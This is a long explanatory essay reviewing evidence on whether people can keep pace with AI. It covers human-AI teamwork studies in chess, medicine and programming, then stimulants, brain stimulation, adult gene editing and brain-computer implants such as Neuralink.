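Correspondence chess gives people their best chance. According to The Spectator Australia, players may use computers freely and think about a move for days or even weeks. Each of the first 30 world championships, from 1950 to 2019, had a single winner. The 31st, which ended in 2022, had three. Jon Edwards won the 32nd outright, but the 33rd, which ended in 2025, had ten winners. Skill or luck could therefore still separate the players a few years ago, but the ten-way tie suggests that this is now rare.

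The tie shows that any remaining human contribution seldom wins games, but it doesn't prove that people add nothing. If correct play leads to a draw, a flawless team and a nearly flawless engine may finish level, and no engine plays in the championship without a human partner for comparison.

Leading chess engines now work on different principles, so the choice between them matters again. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) notes that a program, rather than a person, now makes even this choice.

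Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, propose a measure that fits this history. They divide the thinking done by the machine by the thinking done by the person:

augmentation factor = machine's thinking / person's thinking

The factor exceeds 1 when the machine does more than half the thinking, and it grows without limit as the person's share shrinks. By this measure, the most augmented people are those who contribute almost nothing. Fulbright and Walters accept that the measure stops making sense once the machine is an expert by itself, because the person's share falls to zero.

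### Two comparisons

Freestyle chess tournaments let teams of people and computers play against computers running on their own. Most experiments on AI at work only compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, which shows whether the model improves a person's work. To learn whether the person also adds anything to what the model can do, researchers have to test the model alone too, and compare the team with either the person or the model, whichever does better alone.

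In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two working together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would outscore about 74% of unaided people. But the teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23).

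Teams did better than either partner alone when the people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and teams scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

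A review is either real or fake, so each time a person overrules the AI, a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. The team scored four points lower than the AI alone, so bad overrulings outnumbered good ones by four in every 100 reviews. To improve on the AI, people have to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

This gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose that the machine is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, that their errors are independent, and that every question has two possible answers. Then:

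chance that the machine is right when they disagree = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The most the person can add to the machine's score is *h*(1 − *a*), the share of questions that the person gets right and the machine gets wrong. For a person who is right 80% of the time:

| Machine's accuracy | Machine right when they disagree | Most the person can add |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 24 points |
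| 80% | 50% | 16 points |
| 90% | 69% | 8 points |
| 99% | 96% | 0.8 points |

When this person disagrees with a machine that is 99% accurate, the person is wrong about 24 times out of 25. Perfect judgment about when to overrule the machine would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a few careless overrulings would outweigh that gain. People whose strengths lie exactly where the machine is weak could do somewhat better, but they could add at most one percentage point, because the machine is wrong only 1% of the time.

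The type of task mattered too. Teaming up reduced performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* of −0.27), and may have improved it on creative work such as writing (0.19, which could be chance). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the job to each partner in advance, so the average describes only one common way of working together.

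These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built AI agents that find new papers and update the analysis automatically. The October 2026 run includes 420 papers, all on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that teams have fallen further behind.

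Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that something else about those experiments might explain this. Their automated pipeline can also misread papers, and they checked only 30 by hand at each stage. The larger weakness is in the research itself, since only 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not that adding people improved on the AI alone.

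### Physicians with GPT-4

Some of the best experiments testing all three come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders scored both the physicians' reasoning and whether they reached the right diagnosis.

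Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely helped the physicians. One plausible reason is that many used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case.

Later trials found larger benefits. In 2025, Goh's group published a second trial, which tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 percentage points higher and did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, also from 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues had the AI and the clinician each form an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, compared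 with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either team.

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google used 302 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted how often a list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one.

| Task | People without the AI | Team | AI alone |
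|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, Goh's first trial | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, Everett's trial | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Difficult published cases, McDuff's study | 36% | 52% | 59% |

The bird-picture task is the only one in the table where people did better than the AI, and the only one where the team did better than both. In the medical studies, better ways of working together brought the team of physicians and AI closer to the AI's score on its own, but not above it.

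People without medical training lose far more of the AI's accuracy. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and others didn't recognize the right answer among the model's suggestions.

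All of these are written cases, which leave out examining the patient, noticing what a patient avoids mentioning, and persuading someone to take a medicine. Physicians could be the stronger partner at these tasks. However, the models tested are one or more generations old. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a trial published two years after its experiment describes a model nearly seven doublings behind the current ones.

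### Programmers and their agents

Software development has changed so fast that a well-known experiment is out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 programmers to work on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

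Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore poor evidence that it does.

METR found that programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced. Suppose an attempt has a 44% chance of being usable, and a failed one means doing the work by hand. Trying the AI then saves time on average only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 44% of the time the work would take by hand, or about 26 minutes for an hour's work. This limit is harder to meet for people who know a project well, because they work quickly by hand.

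A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 suggested the opposite. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result clearly differed from zero, but METR had good reason to think both understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Programmers relied on AI so much that it was becoming difficult to find out what they could do without it.

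Neither experiment tested AI alone, so neither shows what the programmers added. A later figure from Google DeepMind comes closer to showing this. In a report covered by Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

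The 88% figure does not measure how much effort people put into each change. Correcting an agent with one sentence counts as steering, just as rewriting half of the change does, so people may have done most of the hard thinking or very little of it. They were still involved in most changes, and about one in eight needed no such help. By Amdahl's law, even brief human involvement can limit how much automation speeds up a job, which might help explain why so much automatic coding had not sped up the lab's progress.

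### Goals, checking and accountability

Defenders of human-machine teams can fairly object that chess is a special case because its rules fix the goal. A software team has to decide what to build, and a patient may prefer two good months at home to six in hospital. In 1960, Licklider gave people the job of setting goals, and better chess engines don't make that job obsolete.

The objection is sound, but it leaves people with less work than it may seem to. Setting a goal can take a few minutes, while carrying it out takes months. If machines did everything else, people would still be in charge of the result but would need to contribute little skill or time. An agent can also help people work out what they want by asking questions and showing them options. People could then keep their authority because their preferences count, even if they couldn't keep pace with the machines.

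Checking requires more ability. Some results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, are much easier to check than to produce, so a person can supervise a far more capable machine on these tasks. A diagnosis or a large program is harder to judge. As the table of disagreements shows, a checker who is less accurate than the machine may do more harm than good, and a casual reader will miss most of a very good machine's errors. Checkers would then have to rely on other programs, tests, or much slower inspection of a small sample.

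Accountability can keep a person on the team even when they don't improve its work. A physician, for example, can sign a prescription and answer for it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case a team only has to beat the person alone to be worthwhile. But the physician risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. Such a job might be secure, but it would be poor evidence that its holder is keeping pace with AI.

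### Whether reliance on AI weakens skill

A checker has to stay good at the work, which usually takes practice. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

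This drop could have serious consequences for patients, but the study was not a randomized trial. Different patients came in the two periods, and a heavier workload could also have caused the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the usual prompts, which would be easier to reverse.

Experiments with learners give firmer evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse than them on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Another group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers.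 Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were about the same.

Adults learning on the job showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library new to them. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

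Chess players have mostly used computers as sparring partners and teachers, and their own play has improved. Kasparov credits engines and databases with giving children a top-level opponent at home and a way to absorb thousands of patterns quickly. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, players had broken his record twenty times. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go and found that their play also improved markedly after AI began beating the best of them in 2016.

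Players keep these gains when the computer is off, but the gains are small next to the machines' lead. Kasparov noted in 2010 that a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters, and engines have improved far more since then than grandmasters have.

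## Drugs and stimulation for healthy adults

Drugs, electric currents and gene edits act on the brain itself, unlike a chess engine. Adults could benefit straight away, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But healthy brains have been very hard to improve, and evolution may explain why.

### Algernon's law

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He named the law after a laboratory mouse that becomes brilliant after surgery and then declines in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon". Mutations constantly make small changes to brains. If one made people cleverer without any drawback, and cleverness helped them raise children, it would by now have spread to nearly everyone. A simple improvement that people still lack therefore probably has a drawback.

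The argument is especially strong against drugs. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks a protein that clears the chemical messenger dopamine from the gaps between neurons. A mutation that made the brain produce less of this protein would have a similar effect, and there has been plenty of time for such mutations to arise and undergo natural selection.

The law is a rule of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought people could get around it deliberately but not by accident. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned it into a question to ask of any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They identified three kinds of good answer, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) developed these further.

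One opening for enhancement is that an old constraint no longer matters. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns its share is 60%. A brain that used more energy could have starved our ancestors, but most people in rich countries can eat more. Caesarean sections have likewise made large heads less dangerous at birth. However, most of these openings involve a brain that is still growing, so they don't help adults.

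Another is that evolution could not have made the change. It can't build silicon chips, and it is unlikely to produce a set of changes that are harmful individually and useful only together. It is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

The remaining answer is that people want some things evolution does not favour, such as contraception. This answer applies less well to intelligence, which was also useful to our ancestors, although they had little need for algebra.

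In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) accepts similar exceptions and adds that evolution may have selected against intelligence beyond some point. People could also select for intelligence more strongly than evolution did, but that would require changes before birth.

Bostrom and Sandberg were wary of caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. Bostrom and colleagues see a better case for methylphenidate and amphetamine, because our ancestors had to watch for predators, whereas office workers benefit from concentrating on one task. On this account, the drugs improve concentration at the expense of alertness to one's surroundings, so they should make some tasks harder.

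### When more focus is worse

Even within one task, focus can go too far. Suppose that a line of thought can yield up to ten useful ideas, that the early minutes yield the most, and that changing to a new line takes five minutes. If *t* minutes on one line yield 10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) ideas, then:

useful ideas per hour = 600 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) / (*t* + 5)

The best time to move on is after about nine minutes, which gives 25 ideas an hour. Moving on after either four or 18 minutes gives 22. A drug that doubled everyone's persistence would therefore raise someone who moves on after four minutes from 22 ideas an hour to 25, and lower someone who moves on after nine from 25 to 22. Similarly, psychologists often find that people who start out below average gain the most from stimulants, while people above average gain little or get worse.

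Improving one ability can also harm another. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and a face never looked the same to him. One unusual case can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that forgetting details helps people see what stays constant.

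If evolution has already struck the best balance between two abilities, and each brings diminishing returns, improving one further weakens the other by enough to outweigh the gain. The trade can still be worthwhile for someone whose job depends almost entirely on the improved ability.

### Stimulants in the laboratory

The most useful summary of the drug evidence is *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, by Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020). They pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose of modafinil, methylphenidate or d-amphetamine with a placebo. The participants were healthy and had slept normally, so any benefit would raise performance above normal. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

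| Drug | Studies | Average effect | Plausible range | Clear gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

An effect of 0.21 means that the average person on the drug would outscore about 58% of people on a placebo. On a scale with the same spread as IQ, that is a gain of three points, compared with about two for modafinil. But the tests measured memory, attention and control, so the drugs may not have raised IQ at all.

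Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The drug's average effect equals methylphenidate's, but results vary so much between studies that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a moderate gain. *Enhancement stimulants* reports that a double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

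The true averages may be lower than those in the table. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those had found no effect. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that modafinil did more for people who were short of sleep, so the drug may be better at reversing the effects of tiredness than at improving a rested brain.

### Trying harder at a hard problem

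Most laboratory tests are simple, and it is unclear whether doing better on them means doing better at real work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested people on the knapsack problem, in which they choose from items that each have a weight and a value, and try to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit.

Packing the items with the most value per kilogram first, which is the obvious method, can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. The first item has the best ratio, but it leaves no room for either of the others. Packing the other two gives $14. With 20 items there are more than a million possible combinations, so random attempts are little use and a solver needs a systematic method.

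Forty adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, one per session, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. At each session they attempted each of eight problems twice.

Participants worked harder when they took the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer with d-amphetamine, while modafinil's effect was smaller and could be chance. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack more often. But they were no more likely to find the best solution, which they found about half of the time overall, and the average value they packed fell slightly. Each move achieved less, and the drop was about as large as if the problems had become considerably harder.

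People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, and those who gained less on the placebo tended to gain more on the drugs. Luck would weaken the link between a person's results in different sessions, but it would not make good performers tend to do worse than the rest. Bowman and colleagues traced the change to less systematic search. On the drugs, the first full knapsack that participants tried had less in common with the best one.

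The study gave forty people single doses at the high end of clinical use, so it can't settle what regular users experience, and persistence helps more in some jobs than in this puzzle. But the result matches the trade-off argument's prediction, and it makes keeping pace with AI look harder, because the people closest to the machines' level seem to have the least to gain.

Longer working hours are a more plausible benefit. A drug that let people do ten good hours of work a day instead of eight would multiply their output by 1.25. Against a rival that doubles every 3.6 months, the formula for time gained gives 3.6 × log₂(1.25), or about five weeks. Even that assumes the two extra hours are as good as the first eight and that the lost rest does no harm.

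### Electric current through the scalp

Stimulation from outside the skull has produced gains of about the same size. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak, steady current that changes how readily the neurons beneath them fire. Researchers often combine it with mental exercises, hoping that people will learn more from the practice.

*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomized trials in healthy adults. Everyone in a trial did the same training, but some received only sham stimulation. Compared with sham, the current improved working memory by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.32.

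The gain was clear on the tasks people had practised. On other tests of working memory it was smaller and could have been due to chance, but so could the difference between the two kinds of test. A person who improves only at the practised exercise has not gained much general ability. Even if the whole gain carried over to other tasks, it would be small. People can usually hold about four items in mind. If that limit varies between people with a standard deviation of one item, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations would add about a fifth of an item.

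Alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, may do somewhat better. The Conversation's *Rhythmically stimulating the brain with electrical currents could boost cognitive function* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found improvements in attention and memory, at least in the short term. Older adults and people with neurological or psychiatric conditions also benefited, so the method may restore some lost function as well as raise normal performance. Stimulating two brain regions at once could improve or reduce mental function, depending on how the stimulation made the regions interact.

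Benson-Tilsen considers most such methods too weak to matter. On this view, magnetic brain stimulation might remove whatever stops people from thinking at their best, but it probably won't raise the limit of their insight, because people sometimes reach their best without it.

### Memory stimulation inside the brain

Electrodes inside the brain can stimulate it far more precisely. The neuroscientist Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded how its neurons fired while a patient memorized pictures, and modeled the patterns that occurred when the patient memorized successfully. They then used the electrodes to impose those patterns as the patient studied new pictures.

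The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) describes the first human trial, which included eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury. Their performance improved by about 35% on a test in which they saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay. That is a much larger effect than any drug in the table has produced, but the trial was tiny and, according to the review, nobody has established how widely the result applies.

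A later test, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), was less impressive. It used fixed stimulation patterns, each meant for a particular kind of content. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture category, improving in roughly 15% and getting worse in about 8%.

The timing of stimulation matters as much as its pattern. High-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often impairs memory when it isn't timed to what the hippocampus is doing. The review *Neuroprosthetics* describes a system by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues that monitored the brain and stimulated a different region, the lateral temporal cortex, only when it detected that memorizing was going badly. This improved recall more consistently than stimulation given regardless of the brain's state.

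These methods mostly help a brain perform as well as it already does in its good moments. Suppose that someone memorizes well 70% of the time and later recalls 80% of that material, but recalls only 40% of the rest. Overall recall is 68%. A device that turned every bad moment into a good one would raise it to 80%, but no higher. Hampson's method has a similar limit if it only reproduces patterns from the patient's own successes.

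The work is also aimed at repair. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, from the same research programme, describes the goal as replacing lost function, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory devices largely exploratory. The trials can't show what stimulation would do for a healthy person, who would need brain surgery to receive it. Implants that let people control computers carry the same surgical risk.

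### Editing genes in an adult brain

The most ambitious proposal for adults is to edit the DNA in their brain cells. If Anyone Builds It's call for researchers and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, lists a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argue that this might significantly raise adults' intelligence. The treatment would use CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at chosen places, to introduce genetic variants that are more common in people with high IQs.

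Delivery is the main obstacle to editing genes in the adult brain. An embryo begins as one cell, but each of an adult brain's 86 billion neurons has its own copy of the DNA. The editing tool has to get into the brain, enter a large share of those cells and make many changes in each. Many of the relevant genes have also had their effect by adulthood, and the periods in childhood when the brain learns most easily are over.

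These losses multiply. Suppose half the effect of a set of edits comes from genes that still matter in an adult, the tool reaches half the neurons, and it makes half the intended changes in each. Only an eighth of the effect would remain.

Editing can also damage DNA, and intelligence depends on so many variants that even a rare error becomes a serious problem. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of harming a cell, 500 edits per cell would harm about 39% of the edited cells. Most neurons are never replaced, so the brain could not easily make up for the loss.

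Benson-Tilsen guesses that the "optimistic ceiling" for gene editing in adults is around two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but no trial supports this. Benson-Tilsen also considers treating adults with signalling molecules that might restore a child's capacity to learn, and transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. Both ideas are speculative, and 100 million neurons would increase the brain's neuron count by only about 0.1%.

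A gain of two standard deviations would take an average person into about the top 2%, and a gain of three into about the top one in 700. Either would change that person's life but leave them well short of the best living scientists, whom a superhuman AI would by definition outperform. Scientists who are already exceptional might overtake everyone now alive if the edits worked equally well for them. The stimulant experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, although genes affect the brain in many more ways than a stimulant does.

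## Brain implants and the plan to merge with AI

Drugs and electric currents are meant to improve the brain's own performance. The best-known plan for keeping pace with AI, called "the Merge" in Silicon Valley, would instead connect the brain to machines so closely that a person and an AI system could work as one mind. The companies working on it have made real progress, but nearly all of that progress has been in restoring abilities that people had lost through paralysis.

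### Why its supporters want to merge

Musk and a group of scientists and engineers founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from August 2024, he says its long-term aim is to improve the symbiosis between people and AI, which he hopes to do by speeding up communication between them. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person at only a few bits per second, he says, communicating with the person will be "like talking to a tree" for the AI.

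This argument holds only if people already form thoughts much faster than they can speak or type them, or could take in ideas much faster than they can read or listen.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more worried about conflict than speed. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argues that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet, and that merging is probably the best outcome because it would put everyone on one team. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones, social media feeds and search engines were directing what people do and think. It might later involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendships with chatbots.

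Altman's examples don't support his hope very well. He writes that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms and became addicted to the internet. A feed is closely coupled to its user, but it serves the goals of the company that runs it. A faster connection to an AI would not align the AI's goals with the user's.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the most ambitious version of the plan. He predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to artificial neurons in the cloud. People would then do part of their thinking on hardware that improves as fast as other computers do. This would provide the way to speed up thought that Deutsch's argument lacks, but nobody has built such robots.

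Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to pursue the idea. The company launched in January 2026 with $252 million, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). It aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. OpenAI, one of its investors, says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express their intent, and that AI will help the new interfaces interpret limited and noisy signals.

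Merge Labs describes its work as a matter of "decades rather than years". The AI time horizons METR measures currently double in under four months, so an interface that arrives in the 2040s could help people keep pace only if AI progress slowed greatly or stopped before then.

### From electrode to cursor

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief change in voltage that an electrode can detect from about a tenth of a millimetre away. Neuralink's implant, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). Vance's magazine profile *The Merge* (not Altman's essay of the same title) describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement.

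The next step is to turn firing into movement on a screen. The implant counts how often the neurons near each electrode fire and sends the counts to a computer. During calibration, the participant watches a cursor move and tries to make the same movement with a paralysed hand. Software called a decoder learns which patterns of firing go with which movements. In its simplest form, the decoder adds up the neurons' contributions:

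cursor speed to the right = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is how far a neuron's firing rate is above or below its usual level, and each *w* is a weight the software learned during calibration. Suppose one neuron fires 10 times a second more than usual and has a weight of 0.5, while another fires 5 times a second less and has a weight of −0.4. They contribute 5 and 2, so the cursor moves right at 7 centimetres per second. Current decoders are more complicated, but they rely on the same kind of learned association.

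Cursor control works without anyone knowing what any one neuron represents, because the decoder only has to find a pattern and the participant can see when the cursor goes wrong and correct it.

A decoder can produce text in a similar way. BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants in people since 2004, assigned each letter on a keyboard to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). Ten fingers with three positions each give 30 movements, enough for the alphabet and a few extra keys. Participants attempted the movements, the decoder turned the signals into letters, and a language model corrected the result by predicting what they were likely to be writing, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*.

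Keeping the electrodes in place has been harder. About a month after Arbaugh's operation, only about 15% of his threads were still in position, according to Observer's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Gets FDA Green Light to Implant Brain Chips* (2024). Neuralink found that the brain moved up to three times as much as the company had expected, and decided to place the next participant's threads about 8 millimetres deep instead of 3 to 5. It restored much of Arbaugh's control by changing the software.

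### Cursor records and Musk's megabit

Researchers usually score cursor tasks in bits per second. A participant tries to select whichever target the computer highlights, and the score is:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*

*N* is the number of possible targets, *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula leaves out one target because a keyboard needs a delete key, and it subtracts wrong selections because each takes another selection to undo.

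If the screen shows a grid of 35 by 35 cells, *N* is 1,225 and each correct selection counts as log₂(1,224), or about 10.3 bits. Someone who makes 60 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in a minute scores 10.3 × 56/60, or 9.6 bits per second.

Arbaugh did about as well. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, his early records reached about 8 bits per second, and by July 2024 he had reached 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes working. On 28 January 2026, Neuralink announced that it had 21 participants. According to Tesla North's summary of the update, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), people normally manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, several participants had beaten that range, and one exceeded 10 within his first week. In October 2026, Neuralink reported a new record of 11.32 bits per second.

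On this one task, some people with implants are slightly faster than typical mouse users. That is a real but very small augmentation, and the comparison is with a device from the 1960s.

In the 2024 interview, Musk predicted 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and "maybe" a megabit per second in five years. Going from 9.51 bits per second to a megabit in that time would take 16.7 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, which happens to match METR's latest doubling time for AI. In the first two years or so, the record rose by 19%, about a quarter of one doubling. It would now have to double roughly every two months to reach a megabit by August 2029.

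Under the formula, a user with a 35-by-35 grid would have to select the right cell more than 97,000 times a second to reach the target of a megabit per second. A finer grid would hardly help, because doubling the number of cells adds only one bit to each selection.

The records also suggest that the number of electrodes is no longer the main constraint on this task. Arbaugh scored 9.51 with roughly 150 of them. Musk said that the second participant had about 400 giving signals, yet the best result more than two years later was only a fifth higher than Arbaugh's. The comparison is rough because the people and decoders differed, but if more signals led directly to more output, someone should have scored far above the range of an ordinary mouse.

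### Typing and speaking

Results for text are more useful to patients but look slower. In BrainGate's March 2026 study, one of the two participants reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other participant, who had the degenerative disease ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly. Tesla North reports that Neuralink participants with ALS have reached 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and that Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140, about the speed of conversation.

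Decoding speech directly has also worked outside the laboratory. UC Davis Health (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has used a speech implant at home for about two years without researchers having to set it up. The implant decodes 99% of words correctly, compared with 97% in an earlier study, and keeps up as he tries to speak faster.

These devices can transform the life of someone who would otherwise have to spell out words with eye movements, but they offer little to a healthy person, who can already talk without surgery. In November 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that Neuralink had more than 30 participants before this trial. Musk himself said that healthy people might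 consider an implant once thousands of patients had used one for years at minimal risk, although he also wants patients to be able to communicate faster than other people.

### Ten bits per second

The small gap between implants and computer mice might have a deeper cause than immature hardware. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

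Their measure counts only differences that matter to the task. In typing, hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second.

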